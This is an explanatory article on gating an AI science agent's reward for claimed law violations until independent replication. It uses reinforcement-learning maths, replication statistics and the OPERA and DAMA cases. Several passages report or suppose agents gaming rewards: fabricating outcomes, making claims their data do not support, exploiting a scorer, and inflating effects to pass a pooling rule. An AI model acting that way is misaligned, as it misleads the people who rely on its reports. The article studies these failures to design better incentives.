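# Replication-gated reward for claimed law violations and its costs to reinforcement learning

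## Paying an agent for reporting that a law fails

A replication-gated reward is a reward rule for an AI agent that searches for new science. When the agent reports that an established law fails under stated conditions, it receives no reward until someone else has repeated the work and found the same failure. Rewarding the report itself would be simpler, but a false anomaly would then receive the same reward as a real one. Requiring replication removes this defect, but confirmation can take months and use a lot of money or instrument time, and training methods work poorly when rewards are late and infrequent.

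A *law violation* is a real departure from an established scientific law, while an *anomaly* is an observation that appears to show one. A *claim* is the agent's explicit report that a stated law fails under stated conditions. The *replication gate* is the rule that withholds the reward, and the *verdict* is the replicators' finding that determines whether the reward is released.

### How a reward shapes an agent

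In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that gains points for moving a mug towards the sink and loses points for breaking it. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A *trajectory* is everything the agent observed and did in one full run. For a scientific agent, a trajectory might include choosing a law to test, running an experiment, analysing the data, and either making a claim or staying silent.

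Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ, a number below one, and multiplies each reward by γ once for every unit of time the agent has to wait. The total that training tries to raise is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step on, and so forth. With γ at 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that lies two steps away counts as 8.1.

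In a common family of methods, the agent produces a batch of trajectories, and the algorithm totals each one's reward and adjusts the policy to make the actions in better-than-average trajectories more likely. Suppose the agent makes no claim in nine trajectories out of ten and receives no reward for them, but makes a claim at the end of the tenth and receives a reward of 100. The average is 10, so the trajectory with the claim is 90 above average, the others are 10 below, and the adjustment makes claims more likely. Whether the claim was true affects the adjustment only if it affected the reward.

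According to *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning has become the central approach for teaching language models from feedback, which in practice is usually sparse and delayed. A replication gate would make this feedback sparser and delay it further.

### Why pay for violations, and why not on report

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that an agent with one fixed score to maximise will probably discard anomalous results. If the score measures agreement between simulation and experiment, the agent may drop a material that does far worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, although the mismatch could have exposed a fault in the simulation. The problem is worse if the agent is rewarded for results that agree with an established law, because everyone expects agreement and a genuine failure would teach the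 most.

So there is a case for a bonus. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which AI scientists trade ideas and laboratory time. It suggests a premium for ideas that challenge the consensus, provided that experiments later confirm them. Without that condition, the easiest way for an agent to earn the premium would be to make false claims that contradict the consensus.

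An agent rewarded for reporting that a law fails would earn most of its rewards from false alarms by chance alone, even before any learning. Suppose it runs 10,000 tests of established laws, one of which really does fail, with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. It will report about ten false anomalies and at most one real one, so roughly ten rewards in eleven will be for false alarms. Training then favours whatever produces more alarms, such as running more tests, loosening thresholds, or slicing the same data in more ways until something looks odd. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same exploits in any market that rewards novel findings.

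Broken instruments are worse than noise because their errors repeat. If a balance reads slightly low after every reaction, the products will appear to violate conservation of mass every time they are weighed. An agent rewarded for each report earns more by continuing to use that balance than by fixing it.

The easiest anomaly to report is one that nobody measured, because a language model can write down a reading it never took. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) found that one agent's most common error in a benchmark of simulated worlds was making claims that its own data didn't support, including fabricated outcomes. A high score doesn't show that a result is genuine either. In a cloud-scheduling task described in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, while solutions that exploited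 the scorer typically exceeded 0.015, so a process that selects for reward would favor the exploits.

The evidence suggests that agents seldom check their own work unprompted. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which all eight agents required to re-derive their headline numbers did so, compared with one of eight agents without that requirement. But only one of the agents with the requirement settled on a candidate material that survived an audit, and it did so by luck, since it never looked at the defective entry. None of the agents without the requirement succeeded, a difference that chance easily explains. Re-deriving a number from the same saved inputs catches arithmetic errors but doesn't correct bad data.

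### AutoDiscovery: a reward that does not wait

AutoDiscovery is the clearest working example of an immediate reward for unexpected findings. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built it at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A user supplies a dataset but no question. Language-model agents then propose a hypothesis, write Python code to test it on the data, interpret the output and move on to the next hypothesis. The system decides what to pursue using *Bayesian surprise*, a measure of how far evidence moves a belief, in this case the language model's.

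The original version measured it as follows. Before the test, the system asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true (30 times with GPT-4o) and counts the yeses, k_prior. After the test it puts the results into the prompt, asks n times again, and counts k_post. It turns the counts into two Beta distributions, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability:

prior = Beta(1 + k_prior, 1 + n − k_prior)

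posterior = Beta(1 + k_prior + k_post, 1 + 2n − k_prior − k_post)

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The system records a hit only if the average belief also crosses, reaches or leaves 0.5.

A model asked whether a familiar law fails in the dataset might answer "true" 3 times out of 30 before seeing the results, which gives an average belief of 4/32, or 0.125. If all 30 answers are "true" after it sees the results, the average rises to 34/62, about 0.55, and the system records a surprise. With 26 "true" answers, the average would have reached only 0.48 and the system would have recorded nothing. This test is fairly demanding for a belief the model holds strongly, but it requires only that the results change the model's answers, and those results may come from a faulty sensor.

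In February 2026 the developers loosened this. They replaced the yes-or-no answers with five grades of belief, used the shift in the average instead of the divergence, and gave partial credit to results short of the threshold. Ai2's announcement of the public version, *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), includes an example from breast cancer data, the hypothesis that mutations in the genes PIK3CA and TP53 occur together less often than expected by chance. The model's average belief went from 0.50 to 0.82, and the system went on to explore related hypotheses.

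It does so by Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a hypothesis, and its children are hypotheses that the model proposed after seeing the results above them. In the original version a node H has the score

(surprises found at or below H) / N(H) + C·√(2 log N(parent) / N(H))

where N counts visits and C sets the appetite for exploration. The first term favours branches that have paid off, and the second favours branches the search has neglected. After each test the system passes the new result back up the tree, so a surprise begins to attract further search at once. A hypothesis took 75 seconds on average. The score steers only the search, however, and no model's weights change, so AutoDiscovery is evidence about what an immediate reward selects. It cannot show what such a reward would teach.

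The method found 5 to 29% more surprises than competing search methods across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each. Agarwal and colleagues also had annotators with master's degrees or doctorates in technical fields judge more than 500 hypotheses. Of those found through Bayesian surprise, 67% surprised the annotators too. The figure was 11% when the search instead rewarded the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising, 15% when it rewarded interestingness, and 21% when it rewarded usefulness.

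The annotators stated what they believed about each hypothesis and whether it seemed useful or interesting, but they did not repeat any of the analyses on fresh data. A separate check of 175 hypotheses from one dataset found about 98% of the experiments valid and about 98% of the code faithful to the plan. This supports the quality of the programming but does not show whether the data were sound. The model's stated beliefs are also easily swayed. In one diagnostic test, its belief that health strongly predicts lifespan fell from 0.96 to 0.51 after it received 25 supporting and 25 contradicting "facts". The formal update, which keeps the prior in the calculation, gave 0.74. That update dampens the change but does not check where the facts came from, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that ungrounded output can produce spurious findings when no human is watching.

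Later work supports this. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, reran the belief measurements with the system's earlier findings in view, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. They call the lost surprises spurious, meaning that earlier findings already implied them, not that they were false. Experts agreed that earlier findings were informative for 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, used a language-model judge to rate how well each system's evidence supported its claims. AutoDiscovery's claims averaged 3.70 out of 5, against 4.22 for a plain coding agent with no surprise reward. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and AutoDiscovery beat the plain agent on one of their three groups of tasks, so the ranking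 deserves little weight, but the results still support the more modest claim that a finding can score well on surprise and lack support.

Ai2 reports that users have generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with the public version, and that several social science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification. The search was rewarded before that verification.

### The gate as a formula

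A replication gate puts the payment on the far side of that verification. If the agent makes a claim at time t and the verdict arrives after a delay D, then

reward at time t + D = R if the verdict is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Silence pays nothing. A designer may add two deductions: the checking cost c, which is what one replication attempt uses up, and a false-report penalty F for a checked claim that fails. Write q for the confirmation probability, the chance that replicators will confirm the claim if they check it. If they check every claim, and the agent bears c when the check begins, a claim is worth on average

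V = γ^D · [qR − (1 − q)F] − c

at the moment the agent makes it. In the basic gate F is zero and someone else bears c, which leaves V = γ^D · qR. Payment on report gives V = R. There is no q in that expression, and this is the whole objection to it.

Because the formula includes q, an invented anomaly that no competent replicator would confirm is worth almost nothing. The basic gate removes the profit from false claims but doesn't punish them, so an agent loses nothing by making a hopeless claim instead of staying silent. F and c can penalize false claims, but they also penalize reports of genuine anomalies. Also, q is not the probability that the law fails, since replicators can miss a true effect or, if they are not independent enough, repeat the original mistake.

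The closest published design comes from Tomašev and colleagues. When an AI scientist begins to earn royalties on a discovery, a contract would lock part of the money in escrow and offer a bounty to an independent laboratory. It would release the full sum only if the laboratory reproduced the result. Auditors would not know whose work they were checking. An agent would forfeit a stake if caught in suspicious activity, but not for an honest failure to replicate. *Traxia* (2026), a proposal for scientific publishing by AI agents, would award research bounties in reputation once reviewers accept the answer, which is a weaker condition than replication. The bounty's sponsor would have 14 days to dispute the answer.

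These are rules for markets and journals. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an agent under exactly the replication gate. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) covers a related task, in which agents learn to replicate other people's papers and an AI judge scores them against a rubric, but no one independently confirms the agents' own claims. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) suggests one possible reason such experiments are missing. Testing each of its agent's research proposals would have meant training a model, which was too expensive to do throughout reinforcement learning, so the reward came from a second language model's prediction of the result. Predictions of how a gate would affect a learning agent therefore have to rely on calculation, related experiments and the record of human science.

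### Two claims to follow

All the calculations use an invented example in which an agent can make either of two claims. In the *archive claim*, the agent reports that a law fails in observations already on file, and another team can check this by analysing existing data. In the *instrument claim*, the agent reports a failure it saw on its own apparatus, and checking this requires a second apparatus.

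| | Archive claim | Instrument claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if confirmed (R) | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmation probability (q) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Discount factor (γ), per day | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Delay (D) | 2 days | 200 days |
| Checking cost (c) | 1 | 50 |

Costs are in the same units as the reward, and F is zero unless stated otherwise. Both claims have the same chance of confirmation and the same prize, so any preference the agent develops between them comes from differences in waiting time or cost.

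## What counts as independent confirmation

The two example claims each have a 10% chance of confirmation, but replicators could confirm a claim by rerunning the agent's code on the agent's data, repeating the experiment on a second apparatus, or testing another consequence of the claimed violation. Some of these checks will miss errors in the original work that others catch, so the designer of a gate has to specify which ones release the reward.

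### Ways of checking a claim

A test of *reproducibility* repeats the same analysis on the same data. This check requires the fewest resources, and it catches misreported numbers and results that the agent made up without any data. A test of *robustness* runs a different analysis on the same data to see whether the result depends on one way of handling the numbers. *Replication* in the strict sense requires independent evidence. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, define it as testing the same question with new data, or with existing data that the original study didn't use.

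A test by another method provides stronger confirmation than repeating the original one. If a balance reads low after every reaction, rerunning the analysis reproduces the apparent loss of mass, and so does running fresh reactions on the same balance. To avoid that fault, a replicator could seal the reactants in a flask, set it level against a counterweight on a beam balance, and watch whether the beam tips as they react.

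For the archive claim, the gate's rules must specify whether the second team may use the same observations as the agent. If the team reuses them, its check tests only reproducibility or robustness, however carefully the team works.

### How one error passes twice

Even replicators who collect their own data usually share something with the claimant.

| Shared with the claimant | How the same error produces a second confirmation |
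|---|---|
| Data | A faulty sensor wrote wrong values into the file, so every correct analysis of the file finds the violation. |
| Instrument | A miscalibration shifts the new readings by as much as the old ones. |
| Beam or sample | A mistake about when the beam left, or what the sample contains, affects every detector that uses it. |
| Code or method of analysis | A bug or a biased procedure produces the same pattern from fresh data. |
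| Underlying AI model | Both agents overlook the same mundane explanation because they have the same training. |

When AI agents do the replicating, two agents built on the same language model may overlook the same errors even if they have separate laboratories. A shared part can also hide a real effect, since two teams will both miss the effect if the part is too insensitive to detect it.

### How much a confirmation is worth

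Suppose that 1% of an agent's claims are real. Replications have a power of 0.8, so they confirm 80% of the real claims, and they also confirm 5% of the false ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are real and 80 of those pass. Of the 9,900 false claims, 495 pass. The gate therefore pays for 575 claims, of which 80 are real, or about 14%. As a formula,

P(real, given one confirmation) = π · power / [π · power + (1 − π) · α]

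where π is the share of claims that are real and α is the rate of false confirmation. The denominator is the confirmation probability q, which is 0.0575 here.

If an independent second team checks the 575 survivors, 64 real claims and about 25 false ones pass, so a claim with two confirmations has a 72% chance of being real. A third independent confirmation would raise this to 98%.

If the second team shares the first team's error so completely that it always gets the same answer, all 575 claims pass again. The second check adds no information, so the probability stays at 14%.

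Even a small overlap between two checks makes their agreement much weaker evidence. If the second check copies the first one's answer in 10% of cases and is independent in the rest, a claim that passes both has a 48% chance of being true, compared with 72% if the checks are fully independent. With this overlap, the second check confirms a false claim that passed the first with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, nearly three times the nominal 5%. If it copies the answer in half of all cases, the chance that a twice-confirmed claim is true falls to 22%.

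If the same power and false-confirmation rate apply to the archive and instrument claims, a q of 0.10 implies that about 6.7% of such claims are real and that a confirmed one has a 53% probability of being real. A check that reuses the agent's own data could raise q for the archive claim without making the claim more likely to be true.

### Why physicists ask for five sigma

A 5% rate of false confirmation is far too high for testing claimed violations of established laws. In the earlier example, one law in 10,000 really failed. At that rate, a claim confirmed once at the 5% level has about a 0.16% chance of being real.

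Physicists use a much stricter threshold for a discovery, which *Matière noire* (Alter, 2026) gives as 5 sigma. Sigma is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Noise alone produces a fluctuation of 5 sigma or more in the expected direction about once in 3.5 million tries. With that false-confirmation rate and power still at 0.8, confirmation makes the one-in-10,000 claim 99.6% likely to be real.

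Requiring five independent confirmations at the 5% level would protect against false claims nearly as well as a single strict test, since 0.05⁵ is about one in 3.2 million. But if each confirmation detects a real effect 80% of the time, the effect would pass all five only a third of the time (0.8⁵ is 0.33), and the agent would lose most of its rewards for genuine violations. A single strict test with enough data avoids this loss.

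However, the threshold protects only against chance fluctuations. A miscalibrated instrument can easily produce a 5-sigma result because collecting more data makes its error look more significant.

### How the definition of success decides the reward

Even with independent data, someone has to decide whether the new result matches the old one. The largest recent test of this comes from SCORE, a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded to measure confidence in published research. The Center for Open Science (COS) lists separate SCORE papers on reproducibility, robustness and replicability.

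For the replicability paper, Tyner and colleagues drew a stratified random sample of 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 and made 1,500 of them eligible. They then matched papers to research teams according to expertise, money and feasibility, so the final selection was no longer random. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims. They used original materials where they could and registered their analysis plans before starting. Reviewers, including an original author where one agreed, examined each design in advance. Median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. The main results exclude 27 further attempts that mixed new data with the original data, because these were not independent.

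The most common rule counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By that rule, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. With each paper counted once, the rate is 49.3%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Tyner and colleagues compared thirteen definitions of success. Under the strictest in practice, a paper passed if the original effect fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval, and 28.6% did. Under the most generous, a paper passed if the combined effect was significant when the original and new data were pooled, and 74.8% did. Some definitions could not be applied to every paper, so the samples differ somewhat, but that explains little of such a wide gap. If R is 100, the same research would receive an average reward per paper of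 28.6 under the first rule and 74.8 under the second.

The rules can give different results for the same claim. Suppose the agent reports a correlation of 0.25 from 206 observations, and the replicators find 0.10 from 545, which are the study's median values. The replicators' confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. It excludes zero, so the agent earns the reward under the significance rule. But it also excludes 0.25, so the agent earns nothing under the interval rule. Pooling the data gives a correlation of about 0.14, which is clearly significant, so the agent earns the reward under that rule too.

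If the replicators find a correlation of only 0.02, which they can't distinguish from zero, the pooled correlation is still about 0.08 and significant. The pooling rule then rewards the agent, because the agent's own data have helped to confirm its claim. An agent that learned this could inflate its original effect, or invent a larger sample, and collect rewards for claims that failed replication. Pooling is therefore a terrible rule for a gate, though it may be a sensible way to summarise honest evidence.

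The interval rule has the opposite defect, because it rejects a real violation whenever the agent misjudged its size, even if the replicators find a *larger* effect than the agent reported. The definitions also disagree about which claims succeed, with a median correlation of 0.51 between pairs, so a designer can't fix the problem by choosing one rule and scaling R up or down.

These rates come from social and behavioural science, so they are not estimates of q for claims about physical laws. Replications using existing data succeeded for 51.4% of papers, and those that collected new data succeeded for 47.8%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. This gives some support to using the same q for the archive claim and the instrument claim in the example.

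### OPERA: a fault that survived a repeat

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported an apparent violation of special relativity. Neutrinos seemed to travel the 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, about 58 nanoseconds faster than light would. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* said the result was based on more than 15,000 neutrino events and called for independent measurements. The discrepancy was more than five times the combined statistical and systematic uncertainty, so the claim had already met the physicists' threshold.

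OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn. CERN sent pulses three nanoseconds long instead of the usual 10.5 microseconds, so the team could match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. About 20 new events showed the same early arrival, which ruled out a mistake in the statistical matching. The team also checked its calibration by timing the neutrinos with two separate parts of the detector, but Sioli (2012), in slides for a conference in Melbourne, noted that these parts had their data acquisition "in common". The fault was in OPERA's timing chain, which both the original measurement and the repeat used. A gate that accepted new data from the same apparatus would have released the reward 56 days after the claim.

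An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time signal from a GPS clock on the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. In the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), Adam, Agafonova and colleagues traced the anomaly to a badly connected cable at the end of this fibre. Less light reached the clock, so its electronics took longer to register each pulse and the signal came about 73 nanoseconds late. Because OPERA's clock ran behind, the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. The team also found that an oscillator ran slightly fast, which pushed some time stamps the other way and partly masked the larger fault. After both corrections, the discrepancy was 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty.

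Meanwhile ICARUS, a neighbouring detector, had timed seven neutrinos from the same short pulses. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, reported that the arrival time differed from that expected at light speed by 0.3 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0 nanoseconds. Seven events were enough to test the claim because the claimed effect was so large.

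CERN described the timing of ICARUS as independent of OPERA's, which was only partly true. The ICARUS measurement, by Antonello and colleagues, used the same beam, the same record of when the protons left CERN, the same surface clock, and a precise time link that OPERA and CERN had installed. ICARUS had its own detector and calibration of the path underground. OPERA's fault happened to be in the part that the two experiments didn't share. If the time link had been wrong by 58 nanoseconds instead, ICARUS would probably have confirmed the claimed violation.

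Two other checks depended much less on the shared parts. The physicists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had argued that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by producing electron–positron pairs. ICARUS searched for such pairs, which didn't require timing the neutrinos' flight, and found none. That limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of OPERA's value.

The other check used cosmic-ray muons that passed through OPERA and then through LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) puts the rate at about two muons a week, so the comparison needed years of stored data. The time difference between the detectors jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and returned to normal when technicians reconnected the fibre in December 2011. The fault was therefore present throughout the neutrino runs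 that OPERA analysed.

CERN provided another short-pulse beam in May 2012. ICARUS recorded 25 neutrinos, and *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported that their travel time differed from that of light by 0.10 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of 2.39 nanoseconds. On 8 June, 259 days after the original announcement, all four neutrino experiments at Gran Sasso reported speeds consistent with that of light. This took a little longer than the 200 days assumed for the instrument claim, even though OPERA's replicators already had a beam and working detectors.

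### DAMA/LIBRA: two decades of repeats

The DAMA/LIBRA experiment, also at Gran Sasso, claims a discovery rather than a law violation, but few disputed results have had such a thorough attempt at replication. Its 250 kg of sodium iodide crystals emit a flash of light when a particle deposits energy in them. If a halo of dark matter fills the galaxy, the Earth should meet more of it when its orbital motion adds to the Sun's motion through the galaxy, and less half a year later. DAMA has reported such a yearly cycle for more than two decades.

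*Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (2026) gives the significance of an earlier set of results as 9.5 sigma in the 1–6 keV energy range and 12.8 sigma in the 2–6 keV range. *Hunting dark matter* (Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues, 2026) gives 13.9 and 15.3 sigma with data up to 2024. Each round of new data from the same team has strengthened the result, but this would also happen if the cycle came from something in the laboratory or the analysis.

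Two other teams tested the claim directly with detectors made from the same material, COSINE-100 in South Korea from 2016 to 2023 and ANAIS-112 in Spain from 2017 to January 2026. Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, combined six years of data from each and found no significant cycle. The result excludes DAMA's signal at 4.68 sigma in the 1–6 keV range and at 3.53 sigma in the 2–6 keV range. ANAIS-112 alone excludes it at 4 sigma. Kahlhoefer and colleagues say the full ANAIS-112 dataset, which the team is still analysing, could raise this to 5 sigma.

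The two replicators are not fully independent of each other. *Towards a Robust Model-Independent Test of the DAMA/LIBRA Dark Matter Signal* (2025) notes that both bought their crystals from the same supplier, Alpha Spectra. If some property of those crystals hid the signal, both teams could miss it. There is no evidence of such a property, but the combined 4.68 sigma figure doesn't account for the possibility.

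The verdict also depends on how the teams match their energy scales. *COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (2024) reports a yearly cycle with an amplitude of 0.0053 ± 0.0031 counts per day per kilogram per keV in the 2–6 keV range. DAMA's amplitude is 0.0100 ± 0.0007, so the COSINE-100 value is about halfway between DAMA's and zero and rules out neither. But nuclei with the same recoil energy produce different amounts of light in different crystals. When the COSINE-100 team compared the experiments at equal recoil energies, its value fell to 0.0013 ± 0.0027, about three sigma below DAMA's.

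The analysis may also be at fault. Adhikari, Yu and Lee (2022), in *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method*, applied a method like DAMA's to the COSINE-100 data and found a significant yearly cycle where other analyses had found none. A slowly changing background can produce such a cycle. Theirs peaked almost exactly when DAMA's is lowest, so it does not directly explain DAMA's result, but it shows why replicators shouldn't simply reuse the claimant's code.

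Supporters of the signal still offer explanations. Naked Science's *Темные атомы* ("Dark atoms") describes one, co-authored by DAMA's leader, Rita Bernabei, in which composite dark matter binds to light nuclei such as sodium. That would explain why xenon detectors detect nothing, but it does much less to explain the null results from two other sodium iodide detectors. The article names SABRE South, a similar experiment in Australia, as the key test.

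Under a replication gate, DAMA's claim would have earned no reward so far. It is less clear when the gate should record a final failure. A designer who closes a case at 3 sigma against the claim would have closed this one already, while one who requires 5 sigma would still be waiting. This choice does not reduce the agent's reward in the basic gate, but if F is above zero, it determines when, or whether, the agent is penalized. A recorded failure would not mean that DAMA measured nothing, since the cause of the yearly cycle in its data is still unknown.

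### A confirmed effect is not yet a failed law

When independent teams confirm an anomaly with separate instruments and code, they confirm that an observation disagrees with a prediction, but no prediction follows from a law alone. To calculate where a planet should be, an astronomer needs Newton's law of gravity and a list of the other bodies that pull on the planet. A confirmed discrepancy shows that something in this combination is wrong, and the mistake may be in the list.

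Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. Observers found Neptune almost exactly there in 1846, so Newton's law did not need to change. Mercury's orbit also differed from prediction, turning by 43 arcseconds per century more than the known planets could explain. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915, showing that Newton's law was wrong in this case.

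The anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury were both real, and any competent observer could have confirmed them. A gate that rewards confirmed effects would have rewarded both reports. If it rewarded only failures of a law, it should have rewarded only the report about Mercury, but nobody could have known this until general relativity explained the anomaly in 1915. Finding Neptune explained Uranus's orbit at once. Failing to find Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, could not rule it out, because it might have been too small or too well hidden to see. Evidence that saves a law can therefore arrive quickly, but the agent may have to wait for a new theory before there is enough evidence to reward it for finding a violation.

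In his essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this history to argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may be especially bad at science. In RLVR, an automatic check such as a test suite scores the model's answers. The method has worked well in coding and mathematics, where checks are fast. Patel argues that science lacks such a check for its most important results, because it can take decades or centuries to settle whether a theory is right, and the early evidence may favour the wrong side.

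Patel's examples are strong. Ancient Greek astronomers rejected the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun because the stars showed no parallax, the slight yearly shift this motion should cause. Friedrich Bessel first measured the shift in 1838. Copernicus's model also predicted planetary positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, so a reward for accuracy in 1543 would have favoured the Earth-centred model. In 1815 William Prout proposed that atomic weights are whole numbers, and chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him. Chemists took almost a century to learn that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes. Patel concludes that no one can easily build a training loop for big conceptual breakthroughs, and that a community of AI scientists would need members who stubbornly pursue different research programmes for decades.

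The argument is convincing against a gate that withholds reward until there is a final verdict on the law, but weaker against one that rewards a narrower result. OPERA's claim had a usable answer within nine months because the question was whether the neutrinos had arrived early, not what should replace relativity. Patel also chose famous cases in which the evidence misled people for a long time, and these can't show how often that happens. He concedes that astronomers made progress well before 1838 by using judgement that no one knows how to write down. If so, useful signals exist before the final verdict, though it would be hard to turn them into a reward without encouraging the agent to exploit whoever does the judging.

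A workable gate would therefore have to reward confirmed discrepancies. The agent would state the law, the conditions, and the other assumptions behind its prediction, and replicators would check the observation and as many of those assumptions as they could. Such a gate would reward the agent for finding the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, which was caused by an unknown planet, as well as the one in Mercury's, which Newton's law of gravitation could not explain. Rewarding the Uranus anomaly is reasonable because it led to the discovery of Neptune, but it means that a reward would no longer show that a law had been violated. A designer could keep that stricter meaning by rewarding only true law violations, but confirmation might not come within the lifetime of the agent, the laboratory or the designer.

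## What a long wait does to the reward and to learning

If the gate rewards confirmed discrepancies, the agent can be rewarded before anyone has a new theory, but confirming the instrument claim still takes 200 days. How this delay affects the agent depends on how the designer feeds the verdict back into training, and two ways of doing this are easy to confuse.

With a *late payment*, the agent keeps working after its claim and receives the reward on the day of the verdict. Training discounts the reward for every day in between. With a *late label*, the designer stores the trajectory that produced the claim, adds the reward to the end of it when the verdict arrives, and only then trains on it, so the wait doesn't discount the reward. But the agent has usually kept training in the meantime, so its policy is no longer the one that produced the claim.

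### Late payment and the discount factor

Each claim in the running example has a 10% chance of earning 100, so it would be worth 10 if the verdict came at once. With γ at 0.99 per day, the values before any checking cost are

archive claim: 0.99² × 10 = 9.80

instrument claim: 0.99²⁰⁰ × 10 = 1.34

The extra 198 days make the instrument claim worth about a seventh as much as the archive claim.

Designers often apply γ once per action rather than once per day. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and γ is 0.99 per action, even the archive claim is worth about two hundred-millionths of a unit. A gate with real-world delays therefore needs a discount based on calendar time.

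Raising γ preserves more of a delayed reward but makes learning noisier. The instrument claim is worth 8.19 at a γ of 0.999 per day and 9.80 at 0.9999. The noise arises because a simple learner credits each claim with all later rewards, including those for unrelated claims. Suppose one verdict arrives each day and earns a reward of 100 with probability 0.10. One day's reward then has a standard deviation of 30, and the discounted total has a standard deviation of 30/√(1 − γ²). The table compares this noise with what a single claim contributes. The last two columns give the number of claims the learner must average before the noise is as small as that contribution.

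| γ per day | Value of archive claim | Value of instrument claim | Noise in the total | Claims needed, archive | Claims needed, instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.80 | 1.34 | 213 | 470 | 25,000 |
| 0.9975 | 9.95 | 6.06 | 425 | 1,800 | 4,900 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 8.19 | 671 | 4,500 | 6,700 |
| 0.9999 | 10.00 | 9.80 | 2,121 | 45,000 | 47,000 |

These counts are optimistic because they treat overlapping totals as independent samples, but they still show the trade-off. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9975 makes the instrument claim about five times easier to learn about and the archive claim about four times harder. Above 0.9975, both get harder. Setting γ close to one removes nearly all of the bias against slow claims, but the agent then needs tens of thousands of verdicts to learn that either type of claim is worth making.

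### Late labels and stale trajectories

A late label avoids this noise because it applies the verdict directly to the claim being judged. It also needs no discount. *Stale but Stable* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, analyses language-model training with γ equal to one. But by the time the label arrives, the stored trajectory is *stale*, meaning that an earlier version of the policy produced it.

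Staleness matters because the standard update estimates how the current policy should change from samples of what the current policy does. To use older samples, the algorithm reweights each action by its importance ratio:

ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that took the action

Suppose the old policy reported half of the anomalies it saw on its own apparatus and the current one reports 5%. The ratio for a stored report is 0.1, so the report counts a tenth as much. If instead the old policy took some action 0.1% of the time and the current one takes it 90% of the time, the ratio is 900, and one stored trajectory can outweigh hundreds of others. The reweighted average is correct in principle but extremely noisy. The ratios also multiply over a whole trajectory. If each of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) has become 0.1% less likely,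 the trajectory's weight falls to about 1/22,000.

Training algorithms therefore use a cruder correction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, generates several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. It calculates the ratio for each token separately and clips it, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token's ratio has moved past that range in the direction the update favours, the token no longer contributes to the update. Yang and colleagues point out that this is weaker than a limit on how far the policy can move, because it checks only the sampled tokens and not the alternatives.

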